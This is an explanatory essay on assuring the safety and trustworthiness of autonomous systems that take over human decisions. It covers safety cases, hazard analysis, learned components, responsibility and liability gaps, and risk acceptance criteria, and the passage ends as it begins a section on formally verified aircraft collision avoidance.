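# Assuring the safety and trustworthiness of autonomous systems that take over human decisions

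## Delegated decisions and how safety-critical systems are normally assured

Cars, aircraft, medical devices and ships now make some of the decisions that drivers, pilots, doctors and ships' officers used to make. A delegated decision is one that a responsible human used to make and that a machine now makes and carries out without asking a human first. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of an autonomous system as one that makes and executes decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. Many such systems are safety-critical, meaning their failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Assurance means establishing justified confidence in them, preferably before they go into service. Engineers have a fairly settled way of doing this for conventional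 software in aircraft, railways and reactors, but much of the present difficulty comes from applying it to components that nobody programmed line by line.

Suppose a self-driving car on a city street approaches a dark upright shape at the kerb, which may be a child about to step out or a rubbish bin. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe how such a system works as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide, act. In the sensing step, the car collects raw measurements, such as pixels from a camera and distances from a radar. In the understanding step, software derives more abstract properties from these measurements, for example that the shape is a person, about a metre tall, facing the road. The measurements and derived properties together form a world model, and the car decides whether to brake, slow down or hold speed based on that model alone.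 When the car acts, it changes the scene. The child may see it slow down and step out, or the driver behind may brake too late, and the loop starts again with new measurements.

McDermid and colleagues analyse understanding and deciding separately because errors can enter this loop at different points. If the software labels the child as a bin, its world model is wrong, and even a perfect decision rule will keep the car moving. If it labels the child correctly but maintains speed because it predicts that the child will wait, better cameras will not help. A correct decision can also come too late. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives the example of a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after hitting a tree.

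Machines have long made safety-critical decisions in environments built for them. London's Docklands Light Railway runs trains without drivers, and McDermid and colleagues credit such systems with good safety records. Much of this safety comes from the surroundings. Barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the other trains, so the designers could list in advance most of what a train would meet. Nobody can write such a list for a city street, which is complex, changes constantly and is only partly visible from the car. The goal is also not fully specified. A person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, but the developers of an autonomous car have to specify them for the machine.

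Dstl distinguishes automation from autonomy in roughly the same way, defining an autonomous system as one that can respond to situations its designers neither programmed nor anticipated. People want such systems for this ability, but it also makes their behaviour hard to predict. Usage varies. McDermid and colleagues count the Docklands trains as autonomous, while Dstl's definition would probably make them highly automated. For assurance, whether the environment is closed or open matters more than the label.

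A system that advises or assists also differs from one that decides. Some cars steer and brake while the driver must keep watching the road. Under the United Nations rules for these driver control assistance systems, published on the European Union's legal website EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible and is expected to compensate for traffic rules that the system may fail to follow. The same text includes a warning that drivers trust a system more and supervise it less as it gets better. A driver may therefore stop making decisions, such as how to respond to the shape at the kerb, while still being responsible for them.

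This is one reason why McDermid and colleagues doubt the value of the engineering society SAE's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). They suspect that shared control, around levels 2 and 3, may be riskier than levels 4 and 5, because supervising a machine and taking over from it are both hard. Removing the driver also raises the problem of who is responsible for the decision, which lawyers and philosophers call the responsibility gap.

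### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers use the word "hazard" in a narrow sense, to mean a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Kelly's *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* illustrates this with a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The hazard was an aircraft moving down the runway at about 170 knots without braking. It became an accident because of the surrounding conditions, including standing water, a wind that had shifted to a tailwind, and an earth wall. For the car, the hazard is that it approaches a person without braking, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on whether the person steps out.

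Risk combines the likelihood of a failure with the severity of its consequences, and Dstl adds that exposure matters. If a braking system fails dangerously once in a million hours of driving, a single car that runs for an hour a day would have one such failure in more than 2,700 years, but a fleet of 100,000 such cars would have one every ten days. Some risk always remains after engineers have taken every safety measure. They call this residual risk, and an acceptance criterion states how much of it is tolerable.

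The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) for which the developers designed the system. A car designed for dry streets can encounter heavy rain. McDermid and colleagues therefore want developers to show that the system also stays safe outside its domain, at least where handing control back to a human would be impracticable or unethical.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether that specification is right for the system's real use. Dstl describes these as checking whether "we built the thing right" and whether we built the right thing. If a self-driving car's specification requires it to brake only for people already on the road, a car that does this perfectly passes verification but may still hit a child who runs out from the kerb.

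Assurance draws on evidence about the process (how the developers worked and who reviewed them) and about the product, mainly tests. Assurance is never a guarantee. Dstl advises teams to look for evidence against their own system too, and suspects that a team that has found none has not looked hard enough. A safety case organises all this evidence. BSI's *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The environment matters because, as McDermid and colleagues point out, the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home.

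### The "4+1" principles and the learned component

Aviation uses DO-178C as its standard for safety-critical software, the car industry uses ISO 26262, and IEC 61508 applies across sectors. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identify four principles common to these standards and one more that cuts across the four, which they call "4+1". The principles concern software in general, and their examples come from conventional engineering. Each principle is harder to apply to a learned component, such as the one that typically recognises pedestrians in a self-driving car, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

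Engineers ask how the software could contribute to a hazard and write requirements that rule this out. Each requirement has to specify the failure, because a general demand for correctness is too vague. Hawkins and colleagues cite infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into the body. The software in some pumps could read one keystroke as several, turning an intended 10 millilitres an hour into 100. A requirement against this failure is easy to write once somebody knows about it.

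The car's hazards are easy to name as well. It may fail to brake for a person, or brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. No written rule identifies every pedestrian in every posture, coat and light, so developers use machine learning, and training images replace the rule. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of requirements. Nobody has required what the images leave out, and the difference between what people want and what they have managed to specify is called the specification gap. The list of hazards is uncertain too. McDermid and colleagues think that in complex surroundings engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, so somebody has to judge whether there are enough scenarios.

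**The intent survives decomposition.** Designers break a general requirement down into detailed ones, and at Warsaw the detailed ones did not preserve the intent. The A320's general requirement was sound. It prohibited deploying the spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift) or the thrust reversers in the air. The designers had to define "on the ground" in terms that software could check. For the spoilers, the software checked for a load of over 12 tons on each of the two main landing gears, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, it checked only the load.

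The pilot had banked the aircraft and come in slightly fast to allow for a crosswind, but the wind turned out to be a tailwind. Only one landing gear took the weight, and its wheels slid over the water without spinning up, so neither condition for braking was met. The crew could not override the software. By Kelly's approximate figures, the aircraft travelled 950 metres in twelve seconds before braking began. The software had worked as specified, but two of the 70 people aboard died.

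A learned component often has no chain of detailed requirements to check. A developer can refine "do not hit pedestrians" into "detect a pedestrian at 40 metres", but the level below that consists of a great many numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. According to Dstl, high-level requirements for autonomous systems may be vague and influence the details only indirectly. A statistical requirement tends to fill this gap, such as finding 99 per cent of the pedestrians in a set of test images. A detector could meet that requirement even if most of the pedestrians it missed were small children standing between parked cars, which is surely not what anyone intended.

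**The software satisfies its requirements.** Even for conventional software, Hawkins and colleagues think that this usually takes several techniques together. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander probably because the software shut down the descent engines too early, and the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. For a pedestrian detector, developers set aside images that they did not use in training and count the errors on those. (Dstl compares using the same data for both purposes to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers.)

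A good score shows that the detector works on images like the ones in the test, but a street will sooner or later contain something unlike them. The score also applies only to one combination of data, algorithm and hardware, and Dstl advises testing again whenever any of these changes. The computer in the vehicle is often different from the one on which the developers trained the model, and may store numbers less precisely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Mathematical proof can give more assurance about a program's core logic, but Hawkins and colleagues note that it is difficult to show that the mathematical model matches reality. For the car, such a model would have to include what a pedestrian looks like.

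Engineers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour because software can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to forbid. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flew out of Perth with an accelerometer that had failed about four years earlier. The software had ignored it and used a back-up, as specified. When the back-up failed too, the software returned to the first accelerometer, because after a shutdown and restart it no longer had that unit marked as faulty. This caused spurious warnings and dangerous autopilot commands, and the pilot had to disengage the autopilot and rely on air traffic control to get back to Perth.

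Systematic analysis of the design might have exposed this flaw, since a person can read the logic and ask what happens after a restart. A trained network has no comparable logic to read. This is a serious obstacle if, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of the system and its hazards. Engineers can still plan for the network's errors without knowing their internal cause. McDermid and colleagues say developers must analyse how failures such as missed objects and wrong classifications affect the whole vehicle.

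**Confidence matches risk.** This "+1" principle determines how much evidence the other principles need. If the primary flight computer of a Boeing 777 fails, the crew could lose control with nothing to fall back on, so its developers used triple redundancy and gathered evidence that included mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a computerised protection system works alongside a hard-wired one. Their failures are independent enough that the computerised system needs less assurance than it would alone. A car maker might add a simple radar brake to reduce the assurance its camera system needs, but it would have to show that the radar and the camera do not miss the same pedestrians.

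There is also no agreed measure of how much assurance is enough. ISO 26262 bases its requirements partly on how controllable the vehicle remains, but a person in the back seat can do little to control it. McDermid and colleagues concede that their own guidance is not precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs. They do offer AMLAS, a procedure for learned components that runs from requirements and training data through training and testing to a check that the results still hold on the vehicle's hardware. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS, without its developers' involvement, to write a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency brake. There is therefore a safety case for almost exactly the decision at the kerb, and the argument is now about how much confidence such a case deserves.

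### Faults and functional insufficiencies

The car industry divides these dangers between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a bug in the brake controller. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing breaks but the specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. An example is a working camera that cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark hedge. The A320 landing at Warsaw involved the same kind of insufficiency, although the standard applies only to road vehicles. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 handles.

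The difference matters in practice because engineers can find many faults by comparing the car with its specification, but not errors in the specification itself. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an SAE paper, rates the two standards together as insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and adds two newer ones. UL 4600 focuses on the safety case, and ISO 5083 on design, verification and validation. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025.

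### Evidence before and after deployment

Developers can gather much of the evidence for a safety case before a system enters service. They can analyse hazards, document their process, prove properties of the simpler parts, test the learned components on new data, and run the whole system in simulation, on a track and on the road under supervision. Makers of medical devices can run clinical trials, and researchers can study how people supervise a machine. At a workshop reported by Abeywickrama and colleagues, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies wanted both simulated and physical tests, with trials in restricted environments before wider use. They also wanted evidence that human operators can intervene when needed.

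Some evidence about safety can be gathered only once a system is in use. Deaths are rare per kilometre driven, so a test programme of ordinary length reveals little about how often they will happen. Drivers who supervise attentively in the first week may stop doing so by the sixth month. Other road users may learn that the cars always yield, and step out more freely. The street changes too. A safety case that was right at launch can therefore become wrong even if the car stays the same. Wagner and Carlan warn that the validity and soundness of an automated vehicle's safety case may change, because the environment it was written for is complex and unpredictable.

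Regulators have begun to ask for safety evidence from both before and after launch. UN News (2026) reports that new United Nations regulations on automated driving require a manufacturer to use credible test environments to demonstrate that its system "poses no unreasonable risk", and then to keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform. The British government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* also lists in-service monitoring, alongside the safety case and the evaluation of test methods. Approval still has to rest on what the manufacturer knows before launch, when nobody has yet measured how often the system hurts people in ordinary use.

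## Conceptual and legal analysis: what makes a delegated decision safe and trustworthy

Nobody can judge whether the evidence for a driverless car is sufficient until someone has decided what it must show. A test programme may help to estimate how many people a fleet will kill, but it cannot settle whether it is acceptable for a fleet to kill more pedestrians if it kills fewer people overall, or who should answer for the deaths that remain. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers approach these questions mostly by defining terms, working through examples, and looking for cases where a plausible rule gives an answer that hardly anyone would accept. This analysis can expose a bad criterion, but it cannot show how any particular car behaves.

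*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) draws on engineering, medicine, law and philosophy to argue that delegating a decision to a machine opens three gaps. The semantic gap is between what people intend the machine to do and what they can specify. The responsibility gap arises when no human has the control and knowledge that blame requires, and the liability gap arises when an injured person has nobody to claim compensation from. The paper attributes all three to the unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of the decision itself.

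### The semantic gap

An autonomous van comes up behind an obstacle in its lane, on a road where traffic rules forbid crossing the solid centre line. A human driver would probably wait for a break in the traffic and cross the line anyway. A van that always obeys the rule stops, and Burton and colleagues point out that other drivers may not expect this and may hit it from behind. So the developers add an exception that lets the van cross the line when the obstacle is stationary and the road ahead is clear. But a queue of cars at a red light is also stationary, so the van now overtakes it. The developers can add a condition about queues, and then another about funeral processions. They would recognise the right behaviour in each case, but they cannot write all of it down in advance. Dstl's term "specification gap" describes much the same problem.

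With machine learning, developers can show the system examples of good driving instead of writing a full specification. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem. The developers must now demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an intention that nobody wrote down. A classifier might give an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, then 26 per cent for a human and 67 per cent for a road sign in the next, although to a human viewer the two frames look identical.

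Burton and colleagues find the same gap in AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The system uses 48 variables from the electronic record to sort each patient into one of 750 states, and ignores how the patient reached that state. Doctors intend to cure the patient, but the developers specified moves towards states with higher scores. Since some fluid losses never enter the record, the system may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. AI Clinician only advises, so the doctor can refuse, but if the recommendation went straight to the pump, the patient would receive the excess fluid.

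The A320 at Warsaw had no learned component, and its designers still failed to capture what "on the ground" meant, so the problem is not entirely new. Burton and colleagues accept that every complex system has it to some extent, and claim only that open environments and delegated decisions make it much worse. Developers can narrow the gap by keeping the van to mapped streets, giving learned components less to do, or having the van pull over when in doubt. Each of these limits makes the van less useful, which is presumably why developers want to relax them as evidence accumulates.

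The gap also affects the safety case. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. If the developers are unsure what the van should do at the solid line, they are also unsure whether their tests covered the right situations. More test results cannot remove this doubt while the argument's top claim is vague.

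### The responsibility gap

Suppose the van crosses the line and hits an oncoming cyclist. If a human had been driving, people would ask whether the driver could have acted differently and whether they should have seen the cyclist. These questions reflect what Burton and colleagues call the control condition and the epistemic (knowledge) condition, which they trace back to Aristotle. A person deserves moral blame for an outcome only if they had relevant control over the action and relevant understanding of its likely consequences. Nobody seems to meet both conditions here. The programmers did not choose this manoeuvre and could not have predicted it, and the delivery company followed the instructions. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a responsibility gap.

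Much public discussion of blame and driverless cars has focused on the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. Burton and colleagues find it unhelpful because engineers design vehicles to drive conservatively and brake early, rather than specifying such choices, and because a real street never offers two otherwise equal options. The solid line is a better example because it comes up in everyday driving.

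They propose using reflective equilibrium, a method popularised by the philosopher John Rawls, to narrow the part of the gap that comes from design. A team including engineers, lawyers and people who know city driving considers boundary cases found in simulation. It compares its judgements about each case with its wider principles and with what is technically feasible, and revises any of these until they fit together. This gives the company a considered reason for what its van does at the solid line, and more control over that behaviour. They concede that the method does not cover events after the design phase and could take too long without firm limits.

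Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can still demand answers and changes where blame in the strict sense does not fit. A second objection starts from the two conditions themselves. The company could not foresee this collision, but it knew that a large fleet would sometimes cross the line wrongly, and it could have held the fleet back. Similarly, a builder who leaves holes in a pavement can foresee that someone might fall in without knowing who. Burton and colleagues themselves say that negligent ignorance is no excuse. If the company released the van carelessly, it seems to deserve blame for the release. If it took every reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a careful driver hits someone through bad luck.

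These objections remove much of the gap but probably not all of it. The van may drive in a way that everyone would call reckless in a human, even though each person who worked on it was diligent. There then appears to be a wrong that no person committed.

A legislature can still decide who is legally responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places duties on a company for each authorised vehicle. Such a statute can settle who explains the crash, who faces penalties and who must fix the fleet, without anyone having to prove who morally deserves blame. Burton and colleagues separate moral from legal responsibility because a person can bear either without the other. Legal responsibility may matter more to the cyclist's family, provided the law assigns it to someone who could have prevented the crash.

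### The moral crumple zone

After an accident involving an automated system, people often blame a human operator who had limited control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

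Her most detailed case of this in aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. As the nose rose further, the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

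The French investigators listed several causes, including system feedback and training, but American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish attributes this to regulation as well as the press. United States regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while the certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Decades of research suggest that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine they have only been monitoring. Certification does not cover that interaction, so when it fails, the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

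She found a similar pattern in reactions to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room gave the operators misleading information about the cooling water. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, attention shifted within days to the safety driver.

Elish chose a few accidents to illustrate a concept, so they do not show how often blame goes to the wrong person. The operators did make mistakes in each one. She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. In that case the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after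 a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes.

Even when a car has no driver, other people can become its crumple zone. Between 2015 and 2017, Google attributed all but one of its test cars' accidents to human drivers, and a surprising number of the accidents were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. If so, those people were blamed for a misunderstanding to which both vehicles had contributed. Handing control back to a passenger in an emergency also risks misplacing the blame. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) therefore suggests that a robo-taxi should stop safely before handing over control.

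### The liability gap

The injured cyclist also needs money, which raises a technical difficulty in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Burton and colleagues describe the difficulty in English law as of 2019. If an employee of the delivery company drives carelessly and injures the cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the driver and the company. The company is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself, because employers are legally responsible for employees' wrongs that are closely connected with the job, a rule called vicarious liability.

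If software replaces the driver, the cyclist can no longer make this claim. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which the company would be vicariously liable. The cyclist would instead have to prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the van, and a company that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely have been careless.

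A claim against the manufacturer has problems of its own. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 the cyclist need not prove fault, but must prove that the product was defective, which is hard if it met the applicable safety standards. Software that arrives over the internet may not count as a product. The manufacturer also escapes if the defect arose after the sale, or if nobody could have discovered it given the scientific knowledge of the time. Both defences suit a system that keeps learning, or whose surroundings keep changing. In negligence, the cyclist would have to show that the design was faulty and that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger. (The European Union has since adopted a product liability directive that expressly covers software, but it does not bind Britain.)

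The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes an automated vehicle's insurer liable, so a cyclist injured by one would probably be compensated. A pedestrian knocked down by a pavement delivery robot may well have no such route to compensation. Burton and colleagues argue that the statute obscures a wider problem, which is that the law rewards companies for replacing employees with machines even where the machines are more dangerous.

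They want tort law to be "tech neutral", so that it favours a new technology only when it is safer. They propose a statutory form of vicarious liability in which courts would treat the system as a person only to make its user liable, without giving it rights or property. They argue that stronger claims against manufacturers would not be enough, because the company using the machine would still avoid the liability it would have if an employee had caused the harm.

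The liability gap is the easiest of the three to close, as the 2018 Act shows for one class of machine. But to hold the company liable for the van's "tort" under the proposal, a judge has to answer the difficult question of whether a human who drove like that would have been negligent. This reintroduces a standard of human conduct into the assessment of a machine, and one of the acceptance criteria below uses a similar standard.

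### Trusted and trustworthy

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. A driver who reads messages while a driver assistance system steers trusts it too much, and an owner who switches off a reliable emergency brake after one false alarm trusts it too little. A manufacturer can raise trust by advertising without making the system any safer, so a survey that finds high public trust is not evidence of safety.

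*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats trustworthiness as something assessors can judge objectively against standards, and sets aside users' trust. But it also defines a trustworthiness quality as a property that stakeholders think "promotes reliance or enables adoption". A friendly voice might count under that definition, which would make trustworthiness depend partly on users' trust after all. It seems safer to count only properties that give people good reason to rely on the system.

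There is some disagreement about which properties these are. Chance and colleagues report one list consisting of safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security, and another based on ethical principles such as justice and doing no harm. They also cite the view that reliability and accuracy are central and the rest follow from them. The delivery van gives some reason to doubt this view. If its training images contain few wheelchair users, the van could be highly accurate on average and still miss them much more often than other people. Measuring accuracy would reveal this only if somebody did it separately for each group, and concern for fairness is the reason to do so.

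Competence within limits is nearly the same as safety. The van should drive well on the streets it was built for and detect when heavy rain has taken it outside its operational design domain. Predictability matters because other people have to react to the van, as the rear-end collisions with Google's cars suggest. If the van brakes for a good reason that nobody behind it can guess, people may get hurt even though its own driving is hard to fault.

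Explainability is less closely tied to safety. A van could be very safe even if nobody could explain its decisions, but investigators would struggle to find out why it crossed the line, and engineers to show that they had fixed the problem. Burton and colleagues note that doctors' explanations of their own decisions may also be rationalisations after the fact, so the human standard is not especially high. They suggest that a right to contest decisions may be more practical than a demand to explain them. Accountability depends on whether some organisation has to answer for what the van does, so it is not really a property of the van. A trustworthy delegated decision therefore seems to require safety, evidence of safety that outsiders can check, a fair distribution of the remaining risk, and somebody who has to answer when things go wrong.

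### Acceptance criteria

Five acceptance criteria are in common use, and they come from different industries and legal traditions.

British health and safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost and trouble of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has treated a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as generally intolerable for members of the public and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, with ALARP governing the range in between.

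French railway engineers require a new system to be, taken as a whole, at least as good as the existing one. A positive risk balance is a similar but stricter test for cars, because matching human drivers is not enough. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause.

The car industry's standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral ideas. But Burton and McDermid observe that ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, gives no guidance on how to set a numerical criterion for the unknown dangers that remain.

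Britain's Automated Vehicles Act bases its safety principles on the careful and competent human driver, a more demanding standard than the average human driver. The average record includes people who were drunk, speeding or asleep, so a system could beat it and still be less safe than a careful and competent driver.

### A fleet that halves deaths and kills more pedestrians

A hypothetical case shows how far these criteria differ. In a region of five million people, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 70 in vehicles and 30 on foot. An automated fleet would reduce this to 50 deaths, 10 in vehicles and 40 on foot. Four million residents both ride in cars and walk, and the other million only walk. Everyone faces the same risk of being killed while walking.

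| | Human drivers | Automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year in vehicles | 70 | 10 |
| Deaths a year on foot | 30 | 40 |
| All deaths a year | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths per million people who ride and walk | 23.5 | 10.5 |
| Deaths per million people who only walk | 6 | 8 |

The fleet passes the railway test and has a positive risk balance because both are applied to the total. It would fail both if the regulator applied them to pedestrians separately. The last two rows show that overall risk falls by more than half for people who ride and walk, although they face more danger on foot. For people who only walk, including some who cannot afford a car, risk rises by a third.

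Halving deaths does not decide whether the fleet passes under ALARP. The risk to people who only walk is 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000, which lies between the regulator's two limits, so the manufacturer must look for further reasonable measures. Suppose an extra sensor would prevent 15 pedestrian deaths a year, the fleet has a million cars, and a sensor lasts ten years. At £60 per car, this costs £6 million a year, or £400,000 for each death prevented. If the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million, the fleet fails without the sensor. At £6,000 per car, the cost is £40 million for each death prevented, twenty times the assumed value. The manufacturer could argue gross disproportion, and the fleet might pass with pedestrian deaths still higher than before. At least in this simple form, ALARP tests how cheaply a risk can be reduced, largely regardless of who bears it. Menon and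 Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems*, count both ALARP and the transfer of risk among the ethical questions in a safety justification.

The comparison with careful and competent drivers depends on how many of the 100 deaths they would have caused, which nobody can observe directly. With 50 deaths, the fleet fails if that number is 40 and passes if it is 60. A regulator could also apply the standard to each situation and ask whether a careful driver would have seen the pedestrians whom the fleet hit. If a careful driver would have seen 25 of the 40 pedestrians, it is difficult to say that the fleet drives carefully, whatever its total number of deaths.

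Whether the risk is unreasonable depends mainly on what causes the extra deaths. If the cars regularly fail to detect people in dark coats at dusk, and the manufacturer knows this and could fix it, most people would probably call the risk unreasonable. If the deaths follow no pattern and no one knows how to prevent them, the answer is much less clear.

### Objections to the average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued against relying on average risk alone, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and in later work with the lawyer William Widen. He accepts that a fleet should do better than human drivers overall, but treats this as one requirement among several. One of his objections is that risk can shift to vulnerable people, as it does with the invented fleet. Another is that a good average does not excuse negligent driving. If a motorist runs a red light and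 kills someone, a court does not excuse him because he had driven for thirty years without an accident. By the same reasoning, lives saved on motorways do not excuse a robo-taxi that drives through a red light in town. Regulators already recall cars for specific defects without first asking whether the model is safer than average. A further, practical objection is that a manufacturer can only predict the fleet's death rate before launch.

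Risk can move between people in much less obvious ways. Menon and Alexander discuss an automated car that keeps closer to a small car in one neighbouring lane than to a lorry in the other. Human drivers do this too, and it reduces the risk to the automated car but puts the small car's occupants in more danger. Menon and Alexander want the safety case to justify such a choice ethically, because it puts the safety of the people in the automated car and the lorry ahead of the safety of those in the small car.

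The best argument on the other side is that waiting leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, compared scenarios for introducing automated cars. Allowing cars that were only 10 per cent safer than the average human driver generally saved more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In the invented region, each year of refusal results in 50 more deaths on balance. The people who die belong to identifiable groups just as much as the pedestrians do, even if nobody can name them in advance. However, this argument assumes that the predicted improvement is real, and it is much weaker if a cheap sensor could save the pedestrians as well.

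Porter and colleagues try to bring the distribution of risk into the assurance process. They extend the safety case into an ethics assurance argument, whose top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. They define this to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Somebody will always object to a robo-taxi, so the test is whether the objection is reasonable. The idea comes from social contract theory, in which a rule counts as fair if free and equal people would agree to it.

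To support the top claim, a team first lists the groups affected by the system. For a robo-taxi service, these include passengers, pedestrians and residents, human taxi drivers, workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. The team then draws up three tables recording each group's benefits, its remaining risks (including anxiety and loss of privacy), and the limits on its members' control over their own lives. Benefits need evidence too, because a hypothetical benefit cannot justify a real risk.

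The team compares the three tables to judge whether the distribution is fair. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive more benefit or some compensation. The system must not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, representatives of those affected use reflective equilibrium to work towards an agreement. They may attach conditions, such as changes to the streets for vulnerable pedestrians or retraining for taxi drivers. Information about the system and its makers' decisions supports every step. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system if the team cannot remove an unacceptable combination, such as a group that bears only risk.

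The hypothetical fleet would probably fail the rule, because the million people who only walk face a higher risk and, on these figures, gain nothing. To satisfy it, the manufacturer could fit the sensor, or the city could slow the cars near crossings. Giving the walkers cleaner air or cheaper buses might also be enough, though some people would doubt that a cheaper bus fare can compensate for a risk of death.

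Much depends on how the team defines the groups. The problem seems to disappear if the team treats all five million inhabitants as "pedestrians", because most of them also benefit as passengers. It reappears when the team separates out those who never ride. Porter and colleagues want the affected people themselves to take part, which may help, but someone still has to decide whom to invite. They also leave open how to measure psychological harm or exclusion, and how much of either is tolerable. Their robo-taxi service is imaginary, so it illustrates the method without testing whether real companies and residents could agree. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, the argument is one of three frameworks behind a broader safety argument called BIG.

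A harder problem is that human driving would arguably fail the same ethical test. People who only walk already bear a risk of 6 in a million from other people's cars, without having consented or been compensated. If regulators apply the test only to autonomous vehicles, they may protect an arrangement that is both more dangerous and unfair. Ignoring the test, however, means accepting that some people will die so that others can travel more safely. As a compromise, regulators could require fewer deaths in total and also that no identifiable group ends up worse off than it is now. The hypothetical fleet would then need to cut its projected pedestrian deaths from 40 to at most 30 before launch, and its manufacturer would need separate evidence for pedestrians.

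## Mathematical proof: aircraft collision avoidance and other verified systems

A formal proof establishes that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing shows only what the system did in the cases tried. For example, engineers might prove that a model of a delivery van stops before it reaches an obstacle for every speed up to 50 km/h and every gap above 30 metres. No test programme could try every combination of speed and gap, because there are infinitely many. But the proof applies only to the model. If the real tyres grip less well than the model assumes, the van may hit the obstacle even though the proof is correct.

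### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tells pilots how to avoid nearby traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration has developed a family of successors called ACAS X. The version for piloted aircraft gives vertical advisories, such as an instruction to climb, for the pilot to carry out. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives turn advisories. It comes closer to making a delegated decision because no pilot is aboard to question a turn.

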